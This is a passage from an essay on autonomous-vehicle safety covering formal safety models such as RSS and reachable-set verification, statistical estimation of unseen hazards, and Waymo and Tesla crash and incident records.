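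The law can also permit incompatible choices. Under the EU rules, one manufacturer could minimise total risk and leave the danger with the child, while another could shift some of that danger to the cyclist. If both choices are legal, neither company can justify its choice to the injured person by saying that the law allowed it.

Lawlor relies heavily on legal responsibilities but rejects the view that engineers can ignore ethics and just follow the law. He appeals to the rule against driving on pavements because he thinks it is a good rule. If a country's law let wealthy drivers buy priority in emergencies, an AV that obeyed it would be acting legally, but its decisions would be indefensible.

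The German commission also separates wrongdoing from liability. It says that if a faulty airbag kills somebody, the death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer isn't liable if it did everything people could reasonably expect to prevent it. The commission applies the same principle to AVs. A court could therefore find the maker of a car that hit the child at 4.3 m/s not liable, and her parents could still fairly ask why the car was passing the van at 13 m/s.

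## Can safety be proved for situations nobody has listed?

Nobody can test an AV in every situation before it drives. Pek, Koschi and Althoff estimate in *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles* that there are at least 10⁸² distinct traffic situations, more than the number of atoms in the universe. They got this figure by allowing 20 values for each of 63 quantities, such as the positions and speeds of ten other road users.

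A proof can still cover all of these situations if it concerns how each moment leads to the next. Let S be a set of states that includes no crashes. Engineers then have to prove that

- the AV starts in S
- from any state in S, the AV has at least one permitted action, and every permitted action leads to another state in S, whatever other road users do within stated limits

The AV is therefore in S after one step, and so after two, and so on for the whole trip. Mathematicians call a set like S invariant, and they call this kind of argument induction.

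Suppose an AV is driving towards a stationary obstacle. S contains every combination of speed and distance from which it can still stop in time. With the braking assumed in the parked-van example, an AV travelling at 10 m/s needs 8.3 m to stop, so it is in S if the obstacle is 9 m away but not if it is 8 m away. In each planning cycle the AV may do anything that keeps it in S, and if no other action would do so, it must brake. This rule doesn't depend on what the obstacle is, so the engineers don't need to list every type in advance.

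### Following another car

Traffic moves, so S has to allow for what other drivers may do. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how to do this at Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance technology. Their model, responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS), turns the legal duty of care into formulas. It starts from five common-sense rules:

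- Don't hit the car in front.
- Don't cut in recklessly.
- Don't insist on your right of way if others fail to give it.
- Take care where you can't see far.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

For the first rule, the safe distance between a rear car at speed v_r and a front car at speed v_f is

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / (2b) − v_f² / (2B)

or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's response time, a is the most it may accelerate during that time, b is the least it must brake afterwards, and B is the hardest the front car is assumed to brake. The first three terms give the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last gives the distance the front car covers while stopping.

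Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The safe distance is 7.5 + 0.25 + 32 − 14.1, or 25.7 m.

The proof that the rear car never hits the front one works by induction. The rear car sets off only when the distance is safe, and it can't hit the front car until the distance becomes unsafe. The model then requires a "proper response": the rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² for half a second, but then it must brake at 4 m/s² or more until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops too close, it must stay there until the distance is safe. The formula allows for this response and for the hardest permitted braking by the front car, so the cars don't collide. The rear car ends up in a state where the same argument applies again.

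The full model adds a safe sideways distance, and a situation is dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The AV works out its proper response to each nearby car separately and then obeys the strictest limit, so the proof doesn't need a new case for every combination of cars. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to formalise the rule for following another car and prove that it prevents collisions.

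But suppose the front car hits a fallen tree and stops instantly. The last term becomes zero, and the rear car needs 39.8 m. If it accelerated and braked only as the model requires, it would hit the front car at about 10.6 m/s. An AV that held its speed and then braked at 8 m/s² would stop after 21.6 m and avoid the crash, but the proof no longer guarantees this.

### Allowing for every lawful movement

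Pek, Koschi and Althoff's framework computes a reachable set for each road user. The set contains every state that person or vehicle could be in at a given time, starting from any position and speed consistent with the sensor readings. The AV must stay out of all the space these sets cover. This approach doesn't need a separate formula for each manoeuvre.

In one simulation, a pedestrian walks at 1.4 m/s and can accelerate at up to 0.6 m/s² in any direction. After one second she must be within ½ × 0.6 × 1², or 0.3 m, of where she would have been at a constant velocity. After two seconds the limit is 1.2 m, and after three it is 2.7 m. These sets of possible positions soon grow large enough to block the road, so the framework initially assumes that everyone obeys certain traffic rules, such as not driving backwards along a lane. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the framework drops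 that assumption for them.

The AV also needs a fail-safe trajectory, which might brake to a stop or swerve onto the hard shoulder. In each cycle, the framework adds one to the first part of the planner's trajectory. The AV follows the planner's trajectory only if the whole combination avoids every reachable set. If the framework can't verify a new combination in the next cycle, the AV carries out the fail-safe trajectory from the last verified one. The AV therefore always has a verified plan, by the same inductive argument as before.

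In the simulation, the pedestrian crossed on a red light about 20 m ahead of an AV travelling at 13.8 m/s, and the fail-safe trajectory avoided her. The calculations took 14 milliseconds. In *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020) tested the approach on critical situations recorded in real city traffic. The team ran these tests in simulation, according to the Technical University of Munich's statement *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, which also says the software looks three to six seconds ahead. *Fail-Safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization* also reports tests on a real vehicle.

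*Lexicographic Mixed-Integer Motion Planning with STL Constraints* (Halder, Christ and Althoff, 2023) combines reachable sets with a rulebook. The planner considers only trajectories within the AV's collision-free reachable set, then ranks them by traffic rules, progress and comfort. This avoids the problem that an AV which puts safety first may never set off, because a trajectory either passes or fails the collision check, and driving more slowly doesn't make a passing trajectory count as safer. The accepted risk is now in the assumptions behind the check.

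### Speed past the parked van

An AV approaching the parked van has to assume something about who might be behind it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss a child hidden by a parked car, and let the AV assume that a hidden pedestrian won't jump into the road. On that assumption, the AV could pass at 13 m/s, hit the child at 4.3 m/s and still have complied with the model. But they let the assumed speeds of hidden road users depend on the location and on who has priority, and they give pedestrians priority on a typical residential street. A regulator could therefore require more caution without changing the rest of the model.

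Reachable sets show how much more caution this would take. Suppose the AV leaves a gap of g metres beside the van, and a child may walk out at up to u metres per second, becoming visible as she clears the van's corner. She then needs g/u seconds to reach the AV's path. The front of the AV won't hit her if the AV can either stop before it reaches her or get past before she arrives. At speed v, one of these is always possible if

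0.2 + v/16 ≤ g/u

The left side is the AV's stopping distance divided by its speed, assuming the same braking and delay as before. The highest safe speed is therefore 16(g/u − 0.2).

IEEE (2022), an engineering association that publishes technical standards, lists pedestrian speeds from several studies. For a gap of 1.5 m, some of them give the following limits.

| Fastest child the AV allows for | Highest safe speed past the van |
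|---|---|
| 1.5 m/s (average walk) | 12.8 m/s |
| 1.8 m/s (fastest walk) | 10.1 m/s |
| 2.5 m/s (average peak when jogging) | 6.4 m/s |
| 4.0 m/s (fastest jog) | 2.8 m/s |

An AV doing 13 m/s fails even the first test. One doing 10 m/s is safe if the child walks but not if she runs, and children who dart out from behind vans tend to run. Widening the gap to 2 m raises the limit for a child jogging at 2.5 m/s from 6.4 to 9.6 m/s, although it may bring the AV closer to the cyclist. The child could still run into the side of an AV that stays within these limits.

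The AV also has to slow down early enough. Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova (2026), in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, simulated an AV approaching the crest of a hill at 14 m/s, with a stationary car possibly hidden on the other side. As the AV climbed, the distance it could see fell from 50 m to 15 m. They compared three planners:

- The first ignored hidden vehicles, kept its speed and couldn't stop in time.
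- The second had a safety filter that checked its finished plans. It drove normally for two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a car.
- The third took account of possible hidden vehicles while planning. It slowed down in advance and could stop without an emergency intervention.

The second and third planners both avoided the collision, but an AV using the second might brake hard at every parked van. Passengers and drivers behind it would hate this.

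An AV can sometimes go faster by remembering what it has seen. If it saw a moment ago that the pavement leading to the van was empty, it can rule out anyone who would have had to walk along it to get behind the van, but not a child who was already standing there.

Nyberg and colleagues simulated only one lane and hidden vehicles, but the problem also occurs on real roads. They cite three collisions in which something blocked a Waymo vehicle's view, including one in San Francisco in February 2024 with a cyclist hidden by a delivery truck.

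### Choosing the assumptions

Stricter assumptions make a guarantee more reliable but slow traffic down. The next table shows this for the earlier example of two cars at 15 m/s. The last column assumes that every car is 4.5 m long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Safe distance | Cars per hour in one lane |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 21.0 m | 2,120 |
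| 8 m/s² | 25.7 m | 1,790 |
| 10 m/s² | 28.5 m | 1,640 |
| stops dead | 39.8 m | 1,220 |

Preparing for a car in front that stops instantly would therefore reduce the lane's capacity by about a third, compared with assuming that it brakes at no more than 8 m/s². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to choose these braking limits. According to IEEE's 2022 overview, a German regulation already lets an AV assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s².

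IEEE standard 2846 specifies which assumptions developers of safety models must consider. For someone crossing the road, for example, these include maximums for speed, change of direction and response time. The standard also covers hidden road users at junctions, but it doesn't set numerical values for the assumptions. Under the standard, the assumptions should reflect "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour, meaning behaviour that is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

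A child running out from behind a van surely meets that definition, and so does a car that hits a fallen tree and stops instantly. An AV that prepared for every event with a measurable rate would hardly move, so somebody has to decide how rare an event must be before the AV may ignore it.

According to IEEE's *May 2026 Status Report* (2026), the group responsible for the standard has since added scenarios and road users to it and published guidance on applying it. The group's eight active voting members are all companies, including Waymo, Nvidia and Uber, and regulators sometimes attend as observers. Because companies gain from faster trips, I think a public authority should set the number that determines how fast an AV may pass a hidden child.

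No choice of numbers will cover everyone who breaks the law. Dropping an assumption after somebody violates it helps only if there is still time to react, and a driver about to run a red light may appear to be driving lawfully until he does. When another driver responds improperly, RSS requires the AV to take evasive action if it can do so without causing another crash. But a car surrounded by others can't prevent all of them from hitting it, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the only way to avoid such situations altogether is to stay in the parking lot.

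### Blameless but harmful

For this reason, both methods guarantee only that the AV won't cause an accident. Pek and colleagues call their version "legal safety", meaning that the AV never causes an accident as long as other people obey traffic rules. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) defends this narrower aim, arguing that avoiding every situation in which somebody else could hit the AV is neither meaningful nor possible.

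This is reasonable for two cars on a motorway, since both drivers know the rules and each can protect the other by following them. It is less convincing for pedestrians. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider a pedestrian waiting at a red crossing light while an AV approaches on green. The AV may drive at normal speed. It must brake if the pedestrian steps out while it can still stop in time, but it isn't responsible if she steps out when it is too close to stop.

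They also calculate how much room to allow for a pedestrian standing on a residential road. If she accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second and then slows at the same rate, she moves only 50 cm, so the AV has to be able to stay at least that far from where she was standing. This assumes that she notices the danger and stops, but a five-year-old chasing a ball may do neither.

RSS includes a proof that nobody will crash if everyone follows its rules. But when some people don't follow them, a crash can happen in which neither vehicle involved is responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, and the AV behind it hits that vehicle because it can't stop or steer away. The AV isn't responsible, because it was entitled to assume that the car ahead was keeping a safe distance from whatever was in front of it. The car that swerved responded improperly, but it wasn't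 part of the collision.

A guarantee that an AV won't cause crashes is still useful, because it rules out many bad decisions and lets investigators check whether the AV behaved as guaranteed. It becomes misleading when a company presents it as a guarantee against harm. If the proof assumes that children don't run out from behind vans, the company can't use it to defend the AV's decisions when a child does run out and is hit. The company has to defend the assumption itself, since it could have chosen a different one.

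### Checks around learned planners

Neither method depends on how the AV plans its trajectory, so engineers can put the same checks around a neural network. In their 2020 tests, Pek and colleagues used a planner that didn't account for other traffic, and the AV still carried out only safe trajectories. Updates are also easier, because a company can change the planner without proving the safety layer again.

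Formal guarantees are still rare for learned planners. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, found that public evidence for their safety consists mostly of benchmark results, and that practical systems will probably need checks that run while the vehicle is driving.

*SanDRA* (2025) describes such a check for a language model that makes driving decisions. Software tries the proposed actions in turn until it finds one that it can verify, using reachable sets, as safe and compatible with the encoded traffic rules. At the same time, it computes a fail-safe manoeuvre that ends in a state where the AV can safely stay for as long as necessary. On a motorway, this could mean following the car in front under a cruise controller that engineers have proved correct.

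In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a verifier checks what the normal planner proposes, and a separate recovery planner takes over if no proposal passes. The recovery planner is useful because rejecting bad trajectories doesn't give the AV a safe one to follow. The strength of any safety guarantee depends on the verifier's criteria and on whether the recovery plan must pass an equally strict check.

Another approach is to learn the assumptions. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) shrinks the reachable sets by learning, during the trip, how a nearby human driver tends to behave. It proves that the AV will always have a safe plan as long as that driver stays within the learned limits. The AV can therefore drive less cautiously around a steady driver. But if a driver who has been gentle for ten minutes brakes hard for a dog, the learned limits may be wrong just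 when the AV needs them.

An AV verified as safe can still fail to reach its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested simulated vehicles with faulty high-level commands. Ordinary safety checks missed commands that would prevent a vehicle from completing its trip, because the commands weren't dangerous. For instance, an AV could stay safely in its lane but miss the exit it needed. More trips succeeded when a monitor also checked whether the vehicle could still reach its destination.

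### What the sensors miss

All of these proofs start from the AV's picture of its surroundings. Pek, Koschi and Althoff can allow for small errors in a measured position by starting with a larger set of possible positions, but if the sensors miss the child completely, there is no measured position to start from. Nyberg and colleagues assume perfect perception of everything in view, though they suggest treating part of the visible area as if it were hidden. IEEE leaves perception errors out of standard 2846 and warns that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system.

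Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer that engineers can test sensing separately on recorded data, and that at least two independent systems should be able to detect each object. If each system misses one child in a thousand and their errors are independent, both will miss only one in a million. But low sun or heavy rain may affect both at once, and the true rate could then be much closer to one in a thousand. Engineers can find the true rate only by measuring how often the systems fail together.

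## How can anyone estimate what has not yet been encountered?

Engineers can measure how often two sensors miss the same child only in conditions where they have already driven. The same is true of everything else an AV does. Its makers therefore have to use the situations they have seen to estimate how often it will meet new ones and how badly those will go.

The driving situations that a vehicle has not yet encountered are too numerous to list. Describing a single maneuver, such as passing a parked van, by just ten factors with ten possible values each gives 10¹⁰, or ten billion, combinations. A simulator that ran one combination a second would need about 317 years to cover that maneuver alone.

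### Scenario databases

Engineers make the problem smaller by storing each scenario as a description with adjustable parts. A common scheme has separate layers for the road layout, signs and barriers, temporary changes such as roadworks, moving road users, weather, and digital information such as maps. An engineer can put the parked-van scenario in the rain by changing only the weather layer.

Scenarios that differ only in their numerical values form a category, such as "pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction", with the pedestrian's distance and speed as parameters. Engineers take the range of each parameter from recorded driving. De Gelder and Op den Camp (2022) estimate how often an AV will meet each category by counting its occurrences in data collected under the conditions of the ODD. They assume that every possible scenario fits some category, and accept that this may require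 a great many categories.

Simulating rare scenarios only as often as they really occur would waste most of the runs. If one van in ten thousand hides a child who steps out, 9,999 runs in every 10,000 would contain no child. Engineers can instead put a child behind half the vans and correct for it afterwards. Each run with a child then counts as (1/10,000) ÷ (1/2), or 1/5,000, of an ordinary run. If the AV hits the child in 50 of 1,000 runs, the estimated rate is 50 × (1/5,000) ÷ 1,000, or one collision per 100,000 vans. This estimate is accurate only if the figure of one in ten thousand is accurate, and that figure has to come from real streets.

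It is hard to tell when a scenario database is complete. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), which examines about 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, reviews several measures. Some are based on the number of distinct sequences of manoeuvres, others on how much of each parameter's range the scenarios cover. A database could score very well on the second kind by including a child at every distance and speed, yet contain no wheelchair users.

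### Searching for unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, as when a camera works as designed but low sun hides a child. It sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. A developer can address a known hazardous scenario by changing the design or restricting the ODD. The developer must also search for unknown hazardous scenarios and argue that the risk from those still undiscovered is acceptably low. Much of the search is for "triggering conditions", the features of a situation, such as low sun, that set off the hazardous behaviour.

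*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (2023) describes one way to search for unknown conditions that limit a sensor's performance. Engineers build a statistical model of how known conditions affect the sensor, then use a significance test to select recorded scenes for experts to examine. The experts look for conditions missing from the model, add any they find, and test again. The case study used real lidar data.

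The conditions that cause failures can be very odd. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on AV safety for about 30 years, gives an example in the discussion *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021). His team found that a widely used vision system failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests, sometimes through long stretches of video. People wear these clothes to be seen, so few people would have listed them as a danger.

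Outsiders can also search for unknown unsafe scenarios. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware.Universe in simulation and on a track. It showed 6 of the 14 competencies they looked for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found unsafe scenarios that nobody had known about. Finding some doesn't show how many remain, so engineers use statistics to estimate that number.

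### How many miles without a death?

Mileage statistics can account for surprises without anyone having to list them in advance. If an AV drives far enough on ordinary roads, it encounters surprises about as often as they really occur, so its crash rate reflects how well it handles them.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far is far enough. If deaths occur independently at a rate of R per mile, the chance of none in N miles is e^(−RN). To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is no worse than R, an AV with no deaths must drive until that chance falls to 5 per cent:

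N = −ln(0.05) / R

Kalra and Paddock used the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which makes N, the distance the cars must drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to cover it. One death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two raise it to about 578 million. They concluded that companies couldn't demonstrate safety by test driving alone before putting AVs on sale.

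Waymo had driven 271 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the first figure. But *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that its vehicles had already been involved in two fatal crashes by about 127 million miles, although Waymo wasn't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a Berkeley safety researcher quoted in the article, divides the miles by the deaths and gets a worse rate than the human average of one death per 80 million miles.

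Two deaths are far too few for that comparison. The 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.2 to 5.7 deaths per 100 million miles, and the human average of 1.25 is well inside it. The calculation is also slightly unfair to Waymo, because the national figure spreads a death in a collision between two human drivers over both cars' miles, whereas any fatal crash involving a Waymo car is counted against Waymo's miles alone. Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will need around 2 billion miles.

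Kalra and Paddock's formula assumes that nothing is known about the AV except its mileage. A contributor to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 exchange between safety engineers, objects that developers take many precautions before a vehicle drives at all, so the formula should be replaced by an estimate of how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose the evidence before launch justifies 90 per cent confidence that the AV will cause 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, and leaves a 10 per cent chance that the rate is 2. After 100 million miles without a death, the chance of the higher rate falls to 1.6 per cent. This takes much less driving than 275 million miles, but the result depends on the initial 90 per cent, which someone has to justify with evidence other than the mileage.

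### Counting what has happened only once

Another statistic estimates how much is still missing. As *The Voice of Optimization* (2018) recounts, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it during the Second World War, when Turing was working on the Enigma cipher and wanted to know how likely he was to meet a word he hadn't yet seen. Hsu (2025), in *Missing mass problem and Good-Turing estimator*, states the estimate as

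G = (number of types seen exactly once) / (number of events)

If a fleet has logged 10,000 events and 200 types appear only once, the chance that the next event will be of a new type is roughly 2 per cent. This estimate comes from treating each logged event as if it were the next one. Its type would be new only if it appeared nowhere else in the log, which is true of 200 of the 10,000 events.

The estimate can be some way off. *The Voice of Optimization* also gives an upper limit that holds with confidence 1 − β, where N is the number of events:

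chance of a new type ≤ G + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/β) / N)

For an estimate of 2 per cent from 10,000 events, the limit at 95 per cent confidence is 11.2 per cent, more than five times the estimate. With a million events and the same estimate, the limit is 2.9 per cent. This may be good enough for planning a test programme, but AV makers care about hazards that occur once in a million trips. Ohannessian and Mossel prove in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass* that no method can estimate the chance of an unseen event to within a given percentage of its true value without further assumptions about how common the different types of event are.

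The estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If engineers sort all 10,000 events into ten broad types, none will be the only one of its type, so the estimate is zero. If they record every position to the nearest centimetre, every event will be unique and the estimate is 100 per cent. Between these extremes, they have to make the same judgement about relevant similarity that casuists make, such as whether a skip that hides a child is a new type or belongs with parked vans.

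A type that has occurred twice no longer counts towards G, though two examples may be too few to train a network. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) therefore extends the method to types that appear in the data less often than a chosen minimum. Neither version measures danger, because a new type of event might be a carnival float that the AV passes without trouble.

### Koopman's heavy tail

Koopman argues that the number of different surprises matters as much as how often one occurs. In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018), he imagines an AV that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. Its makers test it for a billion miles and fix everything they find.

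| | 100 kinds of surprise | 100,000 kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Miles between meetings with any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| How much the test reveals | each kind about ten times | about 1% of kinds |
| Result of fixing what the test reveals | with luck, no surprises left | one surprise per 1.01 million miles |

In the second case, a billion miles of testing has achieved almost nothing. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed, because there are so many different rare events that together they make up much of the total.

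The Good–Turing estimate distinguishes these two cases. Each test produces about 1,000 surprises. With 100 kinds, almost no surprise will be the only one of its kind, so G is close to zero. With 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the surprises will be the only one of their kind, so G is 99 per cent. A company that honestly logs its surprises could therefore see whether fixing them one at a time is working. Koopman's figures are illustrative, and on his slide the description of the real world as heavy-tailed has a question mark after it.

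Koopman adds in a later essay, *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, that a surprise needn't contain anything unfamiliar. If a pedestrian is resting a hand on the pole of an ordinary stop sign, the AV should stop and then go when the way is clear, but if a construction worker is holding a similar sign on a loose pole, it should stay stopped until he turns the sign round. A network may have been trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs without learning the difference between these two situations.

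He doubts that companies will ever collect enough examples, and points out that they already rely on remote assistants, people who answer queries that a vehicle's software sends when it can't determine what to do. Remote assistance works only if the software detects that it needs help, and machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. The assistant also needs a good enough view of the scene, and enough time and control, to resolve the problem, and will sometimes make mistakes that the software can't catch.

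### When old miles stop counting

All these estimates depend on the next mile resembling the previous ones, which may not hold when the cars move to a new city. In the figures Waymo uses for comparison, human drivers have more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. None of the cities in Waymo's published comparison gets much snow, so its 271 million miles provide almost no evidence about driving in snow.

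New software is a more awkward problem because it arrives every few weeks. In the 2025 exchange, Koopman lists these updates as one reason to distrust mileage totals, and he has suggested that companies "reset the odometer" after major ones. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases, partly because smaller samples give weaker results. It relies on separate tests to approve each release.

If every software update reset the mileage count to zero, there would be very little evidence to judge each release by. Suppose a fleet drives 4 million miles a week and gets new software every two weeks. At Waymo's benchmark rate, human drivers would have about 1.7 serious-injury crashes in the 8 million miles between updates, so a release no safer than a human driver would still have a 19 per cent chance of having none. Most updates presumably change little, so discarding all earlier miles would be too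 strict. But outsiders can't tell which updates change a lot, so they can't tell how many of the earlier miles to count.

### Waymo's crash record

Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but needn't report how far they drive. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns against using these reports to measure safety, since a crash count means little without the number of miles driven. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) notes that Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage but other companies don't, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' crash rates.

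Waymo compares its 271.3 million driverless miles, up to June 2026, with human driving in the same areas. The table gives crashes per million miles, regardless of fault.

| Crash outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | Range allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |

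The ranges are 95 per cent intervals calculated from crash counts implied by Waymo's figures. For serious injuries, the count is about 3 crashes against an expected 58. The intervals treat the human benchmark as exact, although it is an estimate. Waymo builds it from police reports and official mileage estimates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied the same approach at 56.7 million miles. Waymo also raises the human injury rate to account for the roughly 32 per cent of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 per cent.

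Waymo's cars were in 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93. Waymo says that, at its scale, its cars regularly encounter pedestrians who suddenly appear from behind parked cars. So the fleet has already encountered cases like the child behind the van, and its record is decent evidence of how the cars handle them on average.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes on public roads, then kept only those they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police. That left 64 driverless Waymo crashes, 68 per cent fewer per mile than human drivers had. The injury crash rate was 81 per cent lower, very close to Waymo's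 own figure. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, but 4 per cent higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Critics also point out that nobody can be hurt inside an empty car, and Waymo's cars carry no passenger for about half their miles in California. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) estimated how much this matters, using crash reports from all operators. Among the more severe crashes, somebody was hurt in 28 per cent of those involving driverless vehicles and 66 per cent of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only driverless vehicles with people in them, the 28 per cent rose to 44 per cent, so empty cars explain about 42 per cent of the gap. This estimate covers how often a crash injures someone, not how often crashes happen. Empty seats can't explain most of Waymo's advantage, because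 airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

Jang also found that driverless vehicles rarely run into the car in front. In the more severe rear-end crashes, they hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times one hit them, while for human drivers the two numbers are equal. An AV has limited control over the driver behind it, which may be why Waymo's improvement is smallest for rear-end crashes. Injuries in those crashes fell by 48 per cent, compared with 96 per cent at junctions. Abrupt braking could also get an AV hit more often, though Jang found no sign of this in the data.

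Henry Liu, who led the Autoware tests, told Zipper in January 2026 that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis of AV safety. The IIHS study partly addresses this, although it still depends on mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied. Liu also objected that Waymo drives mostly on slow urban streets, which matters less for a benchmark that leaves out motorways. Missy Cummings, who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, argues that a company can't call its cars safe without disclosing how much remote staff help them. The safety record describes the cars together with the people who assist them, so it may not hold if a company expands its fleet faster than its remote staff.

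On the evidence so far, Waymo's cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do on similar streets. But even with an excellent average, the cars could repeatedly fail in a particular kind of situation, and the average leaves out harm that doesn't involve a crash.

### School buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus showing its red lights and stop sign. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to do so, and the company issued a voluntary recall in December 2025. Cummings suggested that a flawed software update might be responsible. Waymo declined to address that possibility directly.

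Nobody needed a statistical estimate to predict that autonomous vehicles would encounter school buses. According to Tech Brew (2026), school buses are too common to count as edge cases. Koopman prefers to call anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, however common it is on the road. Under either definition, the situation was already known, and the gap was in how the cars behaved when they encountered it.

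The problem continued after the recall. On 12 January 2026, a robotaxi in Austin passed a stopped bus that had its lights and signs showing. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, says a remote assistant triggered the incident. The software had correctly identified the question that mattered and sent it to the assistant, which was whether this was a school bus with active signals, but the human backup failed.

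Koopman also cites a March 2026 report that a school district had tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for buses. He speculates that bad behavior is hard to remove from end-to-end models because engineers can't easily work out which extra data will change it. If he is right, even the first column of his table is too optimistic, since it depends on companies being able to fix the problems they find.

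### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across San Francisco, and many Waymo cars stopped in place and blocked major junctions. A single dark traffic light is a familiar problem, but it was unfamiliar for a large part of the fleet to meet dark lights at the same time.

Statistics on individual cars wouldn't reveal how many could need help at once. Suppose 1,000 cars each need two minutes of remote help once a day. On average, one or two assistants are busy at a time. If a power cut makes all the cars need help within the same ten minutes, the company needs 200 assistants. Mileage statistics and the Good–Turing estimate both assume that events are independent, but the requests for help during a power cut have a common cause.

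Waymo said afterwards that it was giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. That should reduce requests. Koopman also wants companies to have enough staff for a surge, and to plan for earthquakes and hurricanes before they experience one.

### Emergency scenes

Robotaxis have also obstructed firefighters and driven into police operations. Koopman (2024) refers to 74 robotaxi incidents involving the San Francisco Fire Department, 11 of them in the Tenderloin, a poor district. Koopman and Widen (2024) explain that ordinary safety measures miss this problem because they treat stopping as the safe choice for the vehicle, even though somebody elsewhere may die if the stopped vehicle is blocking a fire engine. The definition of harm omitted such delays, and more miles of driving wouldn't have revealed them because crash records don't include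 late fire engines.

As of July 2026, nobody had fixed this. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told companies to solve it and planned to meet them. He pointed out that emergency crews don't bring extra people to drive robotaxis out of the way. Waymo had a quicker remedy for a different problem, its cars driving through construction zones at speed. It recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended motorway driving, which removes the situation from the ODD until the software can handle it.

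### Teslas stopped in live lanes

The last case involves Tesla's driver-assistance systems, which aren't driverless and require a human to supervise and take over when necessary. Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two Teslas that stopped in motorway lanes in October 2025, one in Florida and one in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both, and both drivers died. Tesla confirmed in its reports to NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was engaged each time.

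Tesla redacted the account of each crash, the software version and the field about the operating area as confidential business information. The software may have reacted to an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a failure of perception, or stopped because the driver was no longer responding, which would be a badly designed fallback. The two would need different repairs. Because of the redactions, outsiders can't tell which gap the crashes exposed, whether Tesla has closed it, or whether other companies' vehicles have it too.

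## How can a particular decision be defended after a crash?

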